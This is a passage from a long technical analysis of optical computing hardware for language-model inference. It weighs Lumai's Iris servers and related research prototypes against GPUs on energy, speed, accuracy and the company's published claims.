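The forecast assumed hardware that nobody had built. For a 100-fold gain, a machine would have to multiply a vector by a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix every 0.1 nanoseconds and use about 1 picojoule per bit for memory access and conversion. Such a matrix holds 24 times as many weights as a 2,048-by-2,048 tile. The forecast also assumed that the machine loads its weights once and never changes them. MT-NLG would need about 53,000 displays of 10 million pixels each, with one weight per pixel. Anderson and colleagues considered the individual components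 feasible but called building a machine that was large, fast and efficient at once an open challenge.

The comparison also goes out of date quickly, since Anderson and colleagues cited a tenfold improvement in digital efficiency every seven years. At that rate, a 140-fold advantage over a 2020 GPU would shrink to 14-fold by 2027 if the optical machine did not improve. It probably would improve, because better converters and memory help both kinds of machine. The 2023 figures are best read as an upper range for a very large, fully used machine.

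### OptiDecode, a design for the other phase

The most detailed model with a connection to Lumai is OptiDecode, an unbuilt design that Bagchi and colleagues, most of them at the National University of Singapore, published in November 2026. It recomputes keys and values with light during decode to halve the data the machine reads from memory.

The study simulates a single decode step for eight models with 7 billion to 175 billion weights and compares it with an ideal GPU that reads keys and values at its full memory speed and loses no time on arithmetic. At 32,000 tokens, attention is 1.92 to 1.99 times faster for every model with at least 30 billion weights. Smaller models gain less on the fastest memory, with speed-ups as low as 1.10 times, because the digital circuits around the optics cannot keep up. With 1,000 tokens of history, even the largest model gains just 7% unless the machine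 processes several users together.

Attention is only part of each layer, and the rest stays on a GPU. When Bagchi and colleagues included both parts, a full layer of the largest model ran 1.18 times as fast as on an ideal GPU.

They estimated energy by combining published figures for the components. The table gives the result for the largest model, in microjoules (millionths of a joule) per earlier token in each layer:

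| GPU used for comparison | GPU, from rated power | GPU, measured | OptiDecode, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4.82 | 5.84 | 3.66 to 3.68 |
| H200 | 3.58 | 5.76 | 3.37 |
| Blackwell Ultra (rated), B200 (measured) | 4.30 | 5.85 | 3.31 |

OptiDecode's energy is 6% to 24% below the estimates from rated power and 37% to 43% below the measurements. The rated-power estimates multiply a chip's rated power by the time it takes to read the data. For example, a Blackwell Ultra reads one token's key and value (24,576 bytes) in 3.07 nanoseconds, which at 1,400 watts uses 4.30 microjoules.

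The smaller savings are safer to rely on, because GPU measurements include delays caused by software, while the optical design has only been modelled and the model assumes no such delays. Even the rated-power figures may overstate OptiDecode's savings, since a GPU that is mostly reading memory may draw less than its rated power. A modest error in the GPU's assumed power would eliminate the 6% saving against the H200.

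Converters and receiver amplifiers account for 67% of OptiDecode's energy, and the output converters alone for 42%. On-chip memory uses 15%, reading the stored vectors 10%, the laser 2.7%, and loading weights onto the mirrors 1.2%. Based on these shares, one input conversion and one output conversion, including the amplifier, together use about 15 picojoules. The figures from *Optical Transformers* give nearly the same total, although there the input converter uses the most energy, rather than the output converter.

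The result may also apply to fewer models than its size range suggests. All eight models keep separate keys and values for every attention head. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) notes that sharing them across heads has become the default in the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 stores only 2,048 numbers per token in each layer as keys and values, while its input vector has 8,192. For that model, storing the input vector instead would quadruple the memory traffic rather than halve it.

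### A large gain per operation, a modest gain for the system

OptiDecode's savings are much smaller than the cut of up to 90% in data-centre power that Lumai describes as possible. However, the two figures are for different tasks, and OptiDecode's design does far more arithmetic than the GPU it replaces.

Dividing 3.31 microjoules by the 604 million operations needed to recompute one token's key and value in one layer gives 5.5 femtojoules per operation, including the memory and digital circuits. The Blackwell Ultra's figure was 280 femtojoules, about 51 times as much, so the GPU would use about 169 microjoules for the same recomputation.

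In practice the GPU doesn't recompute the key and value. It uses 4.30 microjoules to read them from memory. OptiDecode halves the memory traffic by doing this extra arithmetic, so its 51-fold gain per operation yields an energy saving of only 23%.

In prefill, both machines would have to do the same multiplications, so more of the gain per operation could remain. A 90% saving from 280 femtojoules per operation leaves 28 femtojoules. The conversions in a tile of 2,048 take about 5, and reading the weights for a 4,096-token prompt takes another 3.3. That leaves roughly 20 for attention, networking, the host computer and everything else, so a 90% saving on prefill energy is at least arithmetically possible.

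The energy budget is much tighter if the optics are idle most of the time. In the earlier example of a tile that reloads its weights 20,000 times per second, a batch of 32,768 tokens kept the optics busy only 8% of the time. If the converters drew full power throughout, their energy use would rise from 5 to about 60 femtojoules per operation, and the saving would be at most about 78%. The actual saving would depend on how well Iris can power down its converters between batches, or on how many tokens it can gather for each load. OptiDecode largely avoids this problem because, in long conversations, its weights stay in place while the history streams through. Its results therefore don't show whether a 90% saving is possible in prefill.

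### How far the assumptions decide the answer

An independent simulation of prefill gives a smaller energy saving. *LightCode*, a 2025 paper by Tomich, Zhong and Englund at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulates GPT-2 and a 7-billion-weight Llama model on a mix of GPU and photonic hardware. Moving the large multiplications to the photonic hardware cut energy use by up to 50%, but the fastest arrangements often left them on the GPU.

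Much of that result follows from the inputs. Tomich and colleagues assumed 35 femtojoules per operation for the GPU's arithmetic and 20 for the photonic core, before adding memory and conversion. With figures that close, a 90% saving was unlikely. Anderson and colleagues had used about 150 femtojoules per operation for the A100, and rated power gives 280 for a Blackwell Ultra. The three GPU figures cover different parts of the machine, but their eightfold range shows how much the choice of baseline can change the predicted advantage.

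Estimates for the optical side vary as well. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) assumes 100 picojoules for each element of the input and output vectors, including the laser. At that energy, a tile of 2,048 would use about 49 femtojoules per operation, ten times the figure in the first table. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of 0.017 picojoules per number by scaling a 14-bit input converter down to 4 bits, whereas Anderson and colleagues allowed 10 picojoules for a 5-bit converter. Precision and speed explain part of the gap, but a scaling formula can't replace measurements of the converters in a machine.

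Idle power is another weak point, including in OptiDecode. Its twelve groups of tiles take turns, so each group's detectors are active for only 16 of every 197 nanoseconds. The modelled total implies about 9 picojoules per output conversion, which is plausible for a fast converter while it is active but appears to leave almost nothing for the time it is idle. If all the output converters stayed on, they alone would use about 17 microjoules per token in each layer, four times the GPU's total. The design therefore needs converters that can switch off and on again within 200 nanoseconds.

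Models also tend to leave out the work of keeping analogue hardware accurate. Tomich and colleagues say their model excludes noise, drift and calibration. Bagchi and colleagues evaluate speed and energy but do not test whether a language model still gives good answers when optics recompute its keys and values. If a machine needed more light, higher-precision converters or repeated passes to limit errors, it would use more energy per useful operation, and only experiments can show how much more.

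## What laboratory experiments have shown

The optical design that Lumai's founders adopted at Oxford dates back to the Stanford multiplier of 1978, which could handle only positive numbers. A year later, Tamura and Wyant used coherent light to handle negative numbers as well, but their matrices were photographic transparencies on which each weight had one of two values. According to Spall and colleagues, their machine was the first to combine large matrices, signed numbers and weights that a computer could change.

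### The Oxford experiment

In a 2020 experiment, a micromirror device held the inputs, a liquid-crystal display held the weights, and a camera recorded the sums. Only about 340 by 340 pixels of the liquid-crystal display were usable. Each weight took at least 5 by 5 pixels plus a gap, so the largest matrix was 56 by 56, which allowed more than 3,000 multiplications at once.

The team multiplied random numbers at four matrix sizes and compared the spread of the correct answers with the spread of the errors. This signal-to-noise ratio was 18.6 at size 14, 19.5 at size 28, 16.5 at size 42 and 10.2 at size 56. It fell at size 56 because each weight covered too few pixels for the display to control the light's phase properly. At smaller sizes, accuracy depended mainly on how well the team had calibrated the display. The results therefore give no reason to expect a wide matrix to be less accurate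 if the display has enough pixels, although the largest size tested was far below 2,048.

Spall and colleagues also estimated an efficiency of 100 trillion operations per joule. They assumed a larger display running at a billion operations per second, and counted only the power of the laser light, about 14 microwatts. If the laser, displays, camera and computer together drew 100 watts, the same speed would give 10 million operations per joule. A Blackwell Ultra GPU performs 3.6 trillion operations per joule at its rated power.

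Spall, Guo and Lvovsky later studied training. In *Hybrid training of optical neural networks* (2022), light computed the network's output and a computer worked out how to adjust the weights. In *Training neural networks with end-to-end optical backpropagation* (2025), light also carried the error signals backwards through the network. Training on the machine itself produces weights that compensate for that machine's flaws. This has limited use for Lumai's servers, because most customers will probably bring models that someone else trained on GPUs.

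### Less than one photon per multiplication

In *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021), Wang, Ma and colleagues at Cornell University measured how little light such a machine needs. Their light source was the screen of a 2016 Google Pixel phone. A zoom lens shrank the image so that each pixel of the screen fell on one pixel of a liquid-crystal modulator, over an area of 711 by 711 pixels. More lenses focused all the light onto a detector that could count single photons. In one pass, the machine could multiply 505,521 pairs of numbers and add up the products.

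Because the sum has so many terms, each product needs very little light. At an average of 0.001 photons per multiplication, most pixels contributed nothing to a given measurement, but about 500 photons still reached the detector, and the typical error was about 6% of the full range. The error fell below 1% at 0.1 photons per multiplication and levelled off at about 0.2% from 2 photons upwards. The team suspected that imperfect focusing and stray light between pixels caused the remaining error.

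The researchers then tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using 130 images at five light levels from 0.03 to 3.2 photons per multiplication. It classified about 99% of the images correctly at 3.2 photons, the same as on a digital computer, and just over 90% at 0.64 photons. The results at all five levels agreed well with simulations of photon noise.

The network needed more light per multiplication than the half-million-number vectors did because its sums had fewer terms. Its hidden layers had 100 numbers each, so 0.64 photons per multiplication gave only about 64 photons per output and a random error of about 12%. At the same light level, a language model's layer with 12,288 inputs would collect nearly 8,000 photons per output, for an error of about 1%.

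The photon count covers only light that reached the detector. The modulator blocked about half of the light that reached it, and filters in front of the phone removed much more, because the screen was far too bright for the experiment. The count also leaves out the electricity used by the phone, modulator, detector and computer. For a complete, well-designed machine, Wang and colleagues estimated 0.1 femtojoules per multiplication, about 400 times the energy of the light at 0.64 photons. Even that estimate is optimistic, since it equals 0.05 femtojoules per operation, a hundredth of what the component energy figures in *Optical Transformers* imply for a tile 2,048 wide.

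### Newer machines

Later experiments have tried to do more in each pass, to remove some of the converters, or to run networks that people actually use.

A machine that multiplies one vector at a time needs thousands of passes for a long prompt. In *Direct tensor processing with coherent light*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) multiplied two matrices in a single pass. The team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Aalto University in Finland, gave the light from each row of the first matrix a different tilt, so all the rows could overlap on the display that held the second matrix and still land in separate places on the camera. For random matrices from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50, the normalized error stayed below 10%.

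The prototype also ran small image networks, including a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. These networks had only positive weights, and the team tested signed weights in simulation. The machine, built from off-the-shelf parts, performed 2.62 billion operations per joule, less than a thousandth of the Blackwell Ultra's figure. *Single-Shot Matrix-Matrix Multiplication Optical Tensor Processor for Deep Learning* (Luan, Davis and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to multiply whole matrices, using different colours of light and gratings to sort them.

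Microsoft's machine reduces the number of conversions instead. Parmigiani and Chu presented an earlier stage of it in 2024. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version, which connects 16 micro-LEDs, two liquid-crystal modulators and 16 detectors per modulator in a loop. One modulator holds the positive weights and the other holds the negative ones. Analogue circuits process the detector signals and feed them straight back to the LEDs, and each round takes about 20 nanoseconds. A converter reads the signals only after they have settled, which takes several rounds. Because every round pulls the signals towards the same final state, the loop also corrects some of the noise.

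In tests on images of digits and clothing, the hardware and its digital simulation produced the same label 99.8% of the time. However, the optics held only 256 weights at 9-bit precision, or 4,096 by using 16 sets in turn, while the digital layer that prepared each image had more than 12,000. The loop also works only with networks designed to settle in this way, which most language models are not. The paper's figure of 500 TOPS/W is a projection for a machine with 100 million weights.

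Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) describes a much more complete processor, based on integrated photonics. The processor combines six chips in one package, with about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as four cores of 128 by 128. The processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 0.8 TOPS/W. The comparison with the Blackwell Ultra's 3.6 TOPS/W is not exact, because that figure is for 8-bit numbers, but this processor is clearly no more efficient than a current GPU. According to Physics World, the team thinks the design could grow to 512 by 512 on one die, which should help for the reasons in the scaling argument.

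### Language models on real optics

Lightmatter's processor ran BERT, a transformer that analyses text, as well as image networks and a program that plays Atari games. According to heise's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, it also classified film reviews and generated Shakespeare-like text. These results are the strongest published evidence that optical hardware can run language models accurately, although the models were far smaller than those Lumai hopes to serve.

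In September 2026, Ren, Zheng and colleagues reported a more detailed transformer result in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*. They used a 16-by-16 photonic chip to run a four-layer version of BERT that sorts news articles into four topics. The chip represents numbers by the brightness of light and uses different colours for the positive and negative parts of each input. Each weight device affects the two colours in opposite ways, so the difference between two detector readings has the correct sign. The chip did all the main matrix multiplications, including those in attention, one small block at a time, and digital electronics did the rest of the computation.

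The optical version sorted 90.5% of articles correctly, compared with 93.0% for the fully electronic one. The published scores for each topic are all multiples of 2%, which would fit a test of 50 articles per topic. If so, the gap is only five articles, too few to say precisely how much the optics reduced accuracy.

Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, generated text with a language model of 25.8 million weights. Their chip calculated only the two multiplications in attention, the part that slow displays handle worst, so the result complements Lumai's approach more than it supports it. The text stayed on topic but contained grammatical and factual errors. Ning and colleagues attribute these to the small model and its limited training data, but give no score that would separate the model's errors from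 the chip's.

Some larger claims rest on simulation. *High-capacity computing with self-rectification nonlinear optical neural processor* (Ma, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports in its abstract that a 117-million-weight transformer with optical modules wrote better short stories than GPT-2. According to the figure captions, those results came from a computer model of the optics. On the physical free-space bench, the team classified images of digits and clothing.

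### From signal-to-noise ratio to bits

An *n*-bit number divides a range into 2ⁿ steps, so each extra bit halves the size of a step. Wang and colleagues convert an analogue error into an equivalent number of bits with the formula

bits = −log₂(*error*)

where *error* is the typical error as a fraction of the full range. An error of 6% is equivalent to 4 bits, and 0.2% to 9 bits. Engineers also express a signal-to-noise ratio *S* in decibels and use

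bits = (*S* − 1.76) / 6.02

Ning and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of about 32 decibels, so the signal had roughly 1,600 times the power of the noise. The formula gives 5.0 bits for this ratio, at the lower end of their range of 5.0 to 5.4.

Such figures are hard to compare because researchers measure the error against different things. In the Oxford experiment at size 14, the typical error was 1.7% of the largest possible output, or 5.9 bits. The same data give a ratio of 18.6, or 4.2 bits, when the error is measured against the spread of the correct answers.

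Ren and colleagues report about 8.2 bits for single multiplications and 9.9 bits for sums of 256 products. They measure the error in the sums against the total size of the weights in a row. Positive and negative products largely cancel, so a typical sum of 256 would reach only about a sixteenth of that total. About four of the 9.9 bits therefore cover a range that the outputs rarely reach.

A model that works well with 4-bit numbers on a GPU may still lose accuracy on an optical machine with the same nominal precision. If the inputs and weights are whole numbers from 0 to 15, each product can be as large as 225, and a sum of 2,048 products can reach 460,800, which takes 19 bits to write exactly. A digital chip can keep the whole sum and round it afterwards, but an optical tile adds noise to the sum and then passes it through a converter with perhaps 8 bits.

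Better converters would help, but they would take up chip space. *What is next for LLMs?*, a 2025 review, describes photonic transformer designs in which converters occupied more than half of the chip.

### How errors build up

In a language model, errors from one layer carry into the next. Suppose each layer adds a relative error *ε*, and later layers neither amplify nor dampen it. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the total after *L* layers is about *ε*√*L*. If they all push the result in the same direction, the total is about *εL*. With 80 layers and an error of 1% per layer, the total is about 9% in the first case and 80% in the second.

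Most real models add each layer's result to a running vector instead of replacing the vector, which dilutes the error from any one layer. Small errors in the final scores change the chosen token only when the top two scores are nearly tied, but a changed token can change the rest of the answer.

If prefill ran on the optical server and decode on a separate one, the decode server would use the optical server's slightly wrong keys and values for every token of the answer. Accuracy tests therefore need to cover long answers as well as the first token after the prompt.

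Errors also build up within a layer when a machine has to split a large table into blocks. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues analysed this in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (2026) for a rack-mounted machine at Heidelberg University whose photonic chip has nine inputs and three outputs. When the electronics add the results from *K* blocks, the signal and the random errors both grow with √*K*, so the random errors stay the same size relative to the signal. Systematic errors grow with *K*, so they get larger relative to the signal.

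One layer of the image network had 8,192 inputs, which a nine-input chip has to process in more than 900 pieces. Splitting the layer this way could make systematic errors about 30 times as large relative to the signal. A tile 2,048 inputs wide would split a 12,288-input layer into six pieces, and the errors would become about 2.4 times as large. Wide free-space optics could therefore be more accurate as well as more energy-efficient, provided that the tile itself is accurate.

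### Remedies and their measured effect

The simplest way to reduce errors is to repeat a calculation and average the results. Meyer and colleagues measured an error of 19.4% with a single pass and 10.9% with four. Purely random errors would have halved, to 9.7%. With further averaging, the error approached a minimum of about 3%, mostly because the weights were slightly wrong. Averaging four passes raised the machine's accuracy in digit recognition from 91% to 98.1%, but running four times as many passes would use up much of any energy saving.

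Before running their networks on the chip, Meyer and colleagues prepared them for errors by fine-tuning them with artificial noise in the weights and outputs, a method called noise-aware training. On a harder task, sorting small colour photographs into ten classes, the optical machine still got only 72% of 400 test images right, even with averaging. Moving only the last layer to a digital processor raised the score by 6 points.

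Quantization, or rounding a network's numbers to fewer bits, keeps the network from needing more precision than the hardware can deliver. Ning and colleagues rounded weights and inputs to 5 bits and trained image networks in a simulation that included the measured flaws of their chip. On the chip, the networks correctly classified 90.2% of clothing images and 93.7% of traffic signs, 1 to 2 percentage points below full-precision digital versions.

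Retraining is practical for small networks, but for a model with tens of billions of weights it would be expensive, and customers might not accept a modified model. Lightmatter instead used a number format that groups numbers into blocks, each with a shared scale factor, so a block of very small numbers can still use the converters' full range. Lightmatter says its models came close to 32-bit digital accuracy without retraining. Liu and colleagues, who work for the rival firm Lightelligence, put the accuracy of one image network at 97.8% of the 32-bit result. They also say Lightmatter combined the format with quantization-aware training for more complex work.

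Block scaling is probably the most useful of these remedies for Lumai, because it leaves the trained model unchanged. None of these experiments ran a model with a billion weights on optical hardware, so it is uncertain whether block scaling is enough for a large language model.

### Speed, drift and power outside the laboratory

The speeds in these papers are often theoretical peaks. Ren and colleagues measured the bandwidth of two representative modulators and calculated a peak of 51.2 trillion operations per second for the chip. Their total appears to count the two colours separately, although both carry parts of the same signed number, so the useful peak would be half as high. Sustaining even that speed would be difficult, because the 16-by-16 chip must be loaded 256 times to cover a 256-by-256 table of weights.

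Other prototypes were slow for different reasons. The Heidelberg machine took 62 milliseconds to change its weights, mainly because of its control electronics, and the chip that generated text accepted 12,500 sets of values per second. Microsoft's loop could settle in 180 nanoseconds, but the team sampled each result for 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise.

The evidence on drift covers only hours, but a server has to run for years. Over two hours, Ren and colleagues saw no measurable drift in a weight setting, and the Heidelberg machine's error stayed within 1.1% of its average. Both machines use photonic chips, which hold their alignment better than free-space optics. Ma and colleagues ran their free-space system on a vibration-isolated table. If Lumai's servers need frequent recalibration, they will have less time to process prompts.

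Efficiency figures are much lower for complete machines than for the light alone. Meyer and colleagues projected that their system would draw 2.5 watts in continuous use, mostly for converters and amplifiers, which gives 0.022 TOPS/W. They compared this with about 5.65 TOPS/W for Nvidia's H200, a figure that includes the gain from skipping zeros.

A wider matrix would narrow the gap. If power grew in proportion to the number of inputs and outputs, a 2,048-by-2,048 tile with the same electronics would reach about 10 TOPS/W. That is nearly three times the Blackwell Ultra's figure, but only a twentieth of the 200 TOPS/W estimated for a tile that wide from published figures for component energy use.

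Even these figures don't include all the electricity a data centre would use. Lightmatter's 78 watts are for one processor, and its servers hold up to eight, along with two conventional host processors. A data centre also has to power the memory, network and cooling.

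## What Lumai reports about its own servers

Lumai launched its Iris Nova server on 28 April 2026. The server contains one optical engine and fits a standard data-centre rack. The engine multiplies matrices, a processor carries out the digital steps, and a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, connects the two. Engineers tend to use FPGAs when a design may still change or when they need too few chips to justify a custom one. An FPGA normally uses more power than a custom chip for the same work, so later servers in the range could be more efficient with the same optics if a custom chip replaced it.

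Nova runs the 8-billion-weight (8B) and 70-billion-weight (70B) versions of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Lumai (2026) calls Nova the first optical system to run models with billions of weights in real time, and says that 90% of the Llama workload runs optically. Llama 70B is about 2,700 times as large as the language model that Ning and colleagues ran partly on a photonic chip, which had 25.8 million weights.

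Lumai does not define "real time". Guo (2026) describes the inference as "end-to-end" in *Light Always Wins*, which implies that Nova generated answers as well as processing prompts. It is hard to see how a single engine could do that quickly for the larger model, Llama 70B. Its weights fill about 16,700 blocks of 2,048 by 2,048, and all of them must be loaded for every token generated. Loading them would take 0.83 seconds at 20,000 refreshes per second, the top rate that Spall and colleagues gave for commercial micromirror devices. Nova would generate little more than one token per second, which is slower than most people read. With the 8B model, it would generate about ten. Either the display is much faster than those devices, or the digital processor did most of the decoding for the larger model, or "real time" is a loose description.

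### Speed, power, accuracy and price

Lumai's launch release, product page and blog posts do not give the number of tokens Nova processes per second, its measured power in watts, its accuracy compared with a digital run of the same model, or its price. The company refers readers to a white paper for more detail on prefill.

The closest thing to a speed figure is a target from before the launch, when the Royal Academy of Engineering's profile *Dr Xianxin Guo* gave the planned speed of Lumai's first product as 100 trillion operations per second. Llama 70B needs about 140 billion operations per token, so a machine of that speed would process about 700 prompt tokens per second, or a 4,096-token prompt in nearly six seconds. A Blackwell Ultra GPU is rated at 50 times the target speed. Nova may well have exceeded the target, but Lumai has not said so.

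GPU makers publish much more than Lumai does. NVIDIA reports that one B200 GPU generates over 10,000 tokens per second with Llama 3.3 70B while each user receives 50 per second. For a larger model, NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta's Llama 4 Maverick* gives a speed measured by Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, and compares the accuracy of the 8-bit version with a 16-bit reference on four tests. Lumai could run the same kind of test on the Llama models it already uses.

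Lumai reports one test result. According to its 10 September release, *The Next AI Infrastructure Challenge Is Before the First Token* (2026), Nova demonstrated "approximately 10×" more compute per watt than "GPU-based equivalents" on prefill in the company's own testing. The release does not specify the GPU, precision, prompt length or number of users, or whether the power figure covers the whole server.

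A difference in numerical precision alone could account for much of Lumai's tenfold advantage. Nvidia rates the Blackwell Ultra at 15 quadrillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, 5 quadrillion with 8-bit numbers and 2.5 quadrillion with 16-bit numbers. If Lumai compared a 4-bit optical run with a 16-bit run on such a GPU, switching the GPU to 4 bits could make it up to six times as fast and reduce the advantage to less than twofold.

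The company's executives have also described the tenfold figure in different ways. In *Your inference stack is optimized on one side*, Burr (2026) gives it as energy "per inference", which would normally include decode, and says that Lumai has validated it on models with billions of weights. Two weeks later Spall, the company's chief technology officer, wrote that Iris "will deliver" the saving. In September, in *The Matrix Math That's Breaking Your Inference Stack*, Burr (2026) limited it to "matrix-heavy prefill workloads". This narrower version is the better one to use because it matches the reported test.

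### From research group to government supplier

Lumai's founders include Guo, Spall and Alex Lvovsky, an Oxford professor of optical computing. Electro Optics reported that the investors IP Group and Runa Capital put in £1.75 million early on, and that the public agency Innovate UK gave a Smart Grant. In April 2025 the company raised more than $10 million in a round led by Constructor Capital, a venture capital fund. Lumai (2025) said it would use the money to develop its product, double its staff and expand in the United States.

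At that point Lumai planned to sell a card that plugs into an ordinary server, and Tim Weil, another co-founder, was chief executive. A year later it launched a complete server, with Guo in charge. During that year it appointed René Bonvanie, a former marketing chief of the security company Palo Alto Networks, to chair its board. *Lumai names René Bonvanie board chair for optical AI push* (Lagonsin, 2026) linked the appointment to the company's move from research to commercial sales.

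The British government became a customer on 6 December 2026, when it awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to Lumai and two other British chip companies, Fractile and OLIX, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Lumai's servers will go into the AI Research Resource, a £750 million public supercomputer. The announcement does not give each company's share of the money or any delivery dates, but EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reports that the first phase of the supercomputer should start in early 2028.

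These contracts show that officials found the technology promising enough to buy, but they are weak evidence of performance because the scheme is meant to commit money before a product is proven. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, said the aim was to get the companies' ideas "out of the lab and onto the marketplace".

### Why Lumai chose prefill

Lumai has commercial as well as technical reasons for choosing prefill. Iris would work beside GPUs, so a customer could try it without replacing them. Lumai's *Why AI Inference Hardware Must Specialize* (2026) points out that widely used model-serving programs, such as vLLM and SGLang, can already split prefill and decode between machines.

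Lumai also sees a gap in the market. In *Prefill Is the Bottleneck Nobody's Solving*, Burr (2026) writes that no purpose-built prefill processor is in commercial use yet, though makers of electronic prefill chips would dispute this. He expects demand for prefill to grow as models read longer documents and as AI agents, which call a model many times during one task, send their accumulated history with each call.

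Moving prefill elsewhere would also free GPUs for decode. If prefill takes up 40% of a group of GPUs, removing it lets the same GPUs generate up to 1.67 times as many tokens, provided they have enough memory. An operator that cannot get more GPUs might value the extra output more than a lower electricity bill.

However, agents do not always increase the amount of prefill, because a service can keep the key-value cache from one call and process only the new text in the next. If an agent has a history of 50,000 tokens and adds 1,000, reusing the cache means processing 1,000 tokens instead of 51,000. More frequent reuse therefore leaves less work for the optics. Lumai advertises a three-level memory for large caches, so its engineers have evidently planned for cache reuse.

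### What exists and what is planned

Lumai offers only one server in the range, Nova, for evaluation. The next, Aura, will have several optical engines. Tetra should follow in 2029, with a target of a billion billion operations per second within 10 kilowatts. This is equivalent to its other target, 100 trillion operations per second per watt (100 TOPS/W).

The company's website can blur this difference. Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* first gives the 100 TOPS/W figure for Aura and Tetra, but further down it gives the same figure, in the present tense, for "Lumai Iris" as a whole. The home page calls the technology "production ready at scale". Guo was more careful in April, when he told Nenni that the company was supporting trials and making "progress toward production systems". ARIA will presumably receive Nova, and unless Lumai moves faster than its roadmap, the first phase of the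 AI Research Resource will open before Tetra exists.

At 100 TOPS/W, Tetra would use 10 femtojoules per operation. Under the component estimates for a tile 2,048 wide, the conversions would use about 5 femtojoules and reading the weights for a 4,096-token prompt another 3.3. That leaves less than 2 femtojoules for the laser, attention, the processor and everything else, so the target is feasible under these estimates, but with little margin. Reaching the target speed would take about 15 such tiles, each receiving 8 billion vectors per second without pausing to load new weights.

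A fair comparison with GPUs has to use the same precision. Lumai says Iris supports numbers "equivalent" to 4-bit and 8-bit integers but does not say which the 100 TOPS/W refers to. The table uses Nvidia's peak speeds, with the Blackwell Ultra's rated power of 1,400 watts and an assumed 2,000 watts for its successor, Rubin. Nvidia rates Rubin at up to 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second.

| | TOPS/W | Power for a billion billion operations per second | Tetra's advantage |
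|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra, 8-bit | 3.6 | 280 kW | 28 times |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit | 10.7 | 93 kW | 9 times |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 8.8 | 114 kW | 11 times |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 25 | 40 kW | 4 times |
| Tetra target | 100 | 10 kW | |

If the target is for 4-bit numbers, Tetra would be about four times as efficient as a GPU that Nvidia announced years before Tetra's planned launch. GPUs will improve further by 2029. At the rate Anderson and colleagues cited, tenfold every seven years, they would improve 2.7-fold in three years, which would cut Tetra's advantage to about 4 times at 8 bits and 1.5 times at 4 bits.

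Lumai's 10 kilowatts seem to cover a whole installation, while the GPU figures leave out the host computers and network, so Tetra's real advantage could be larger. But GPUs multiply floating-point numbers, which cover a wider range than integers of the same length and generally preserve a model's accuracy better. Peak figures also don't account for idle time, which could be a serious problem for a machine that changes its weights slowly.

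### The claims of November 2026

The release in Photonics Online contains four performance claims. Three of them are older than Nova.

| Claim in November 2026 | Stated baseline | In the funding release of April 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% less data-centre power | None | Yes |
| 50 times the processing speed | None | Yes, against "silicon-only accelerators" |
| About one-tenth of the total cost of ownership | "Conventional GPU architectures" | Yes, as the cost of inference, against "today's top solutions" |
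| At least 16 times the energy efficiency per inference | "Silicon-only systems" | No |

Lumai published the first three figures a year before it launched a server, so they began as design goals. They have not changed in 19 months, although GPUs have, and a measured ratio would normally change whenever either machine improved. On its home page, Lumai now says its "roadmap" will deliver the 50-fold speed, which is a fairer description than the one in the release.

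Lumai's combined claims about speed and power are also unclear. In 2025 the company promised 50 times the performance "while using just 10% of the power". If both figures apply to the same machine at the same time, it does 500 times as much work per joule. With a Blackwell Ultra at 8 bits as the baseline, that would be about 1,800 TOPS/W, or 18 times the target for Tetra. If the machine instead uses a tenth of the energy for the same work, running it 50 times as fast would take five times the GPU's power. This second reading fits Lumai's other statements much better. On its technology page, Lumai also uses the phrase "90% more efficiently", which literally means 1.9 times the efficiency, though the company probably means ten times.

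Low power use alone can't support the claim about cost, because total cost of ownership also includes the purchase price and maintenance. If electricity and cooling make up 20% of the total and the hardware 80%, cutting electricity and cooling costs by 90% saves only 18% of the total. To reach one-tenth, the hardware would also have to cost 90% less for the same amount of work. Lumai points to its inexpensive optical parts, but without a price and a speed for Nova, nobody outside the company can check whether the hardware is that much cheaper.

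### Testing the claims with one formula

Speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a share *s* of the work improves *k* times and the rest stays the same, the whole improves by

gain = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The share that does not improve, 1 − *s*, limits the gain. If work that takes 90% of the running time moves into light and becomes 50 times faster, the total running time falls to 0.1 + 0.018 = 0.118 of the original, a gain of about 8.5 times. Even if the optical part took no time, the gain could not exceed 10 times. A gain of 50 times overall would require moving at least 98% of the original running time into light.

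The same formula applies to energy. If the remaining 10% of the work uses 10% of the original energy, a total saving of 90% requires the optical part to use no energy. With the tenfold improvement that Lumai reports for prefill, the total saving would be 81%.

Lumai's 90% is probably a share of the arithmetic, but the formula requires a share of time or energy. On a GPU, steps such as rescaling numbers between layers involve little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic, so their share of the time can exceed their share of the arithmetic. Burr writes that matrix multiplication accounts for "well over 90 percent" of the arithmetic in inference, but he includes the multiplications in attention, which are poorly suited to slow displays.

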